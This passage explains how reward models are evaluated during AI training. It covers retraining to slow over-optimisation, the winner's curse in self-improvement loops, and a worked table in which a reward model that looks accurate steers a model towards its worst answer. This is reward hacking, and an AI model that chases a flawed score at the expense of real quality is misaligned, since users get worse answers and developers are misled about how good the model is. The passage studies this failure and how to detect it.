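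They can then train a model on each set of answers and compare the results. Hardly any company has enough projects to test decision analysis in a similar way. Yang and colleagues used a medical test set of 1,000 questions, which they could reuse for every version of the model.

Mistakes are also easier to undo in AI training. Eight years passed between England's disputed value set and the new UK one, whereas developers can retrain a reward model whenever they have new judgements. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, although each round helps less than the one before.

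These experiments can bring back the optimizer's curse, because developers who try many changes keep the ones that scored best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the example of a change that makes a model 1 point worse, measured by a test whose random error has a standard deviation of 1 point. The change will look like an improvement about 16 per cent of the time, and when it does, the average apparent gain is about half a point. Testing the chosen change again on new questions gives an unbiased estimate.

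Testing a reward model on held-back choices can also miss the errors that matter most. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model gives one of three answers:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True worth | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

If developers test the reward model on random pairs of different answers, it picks the better one 92 per cent of the time, because the third answer rarely appears. Training then pushes the AI towards the third answer, which is the worst. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a similar case outside AI training, in which a model predicts accurately on held-back data but the action it recommends achieves nothing.

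Developers can catch this by having people, or a better judge than the one that guided the training, evaluate the answers the trained model now gives. Yang and colleagues could afford to use their stronger judge only for periodic checks, because it cost about 20 times as much as the one they trained against.
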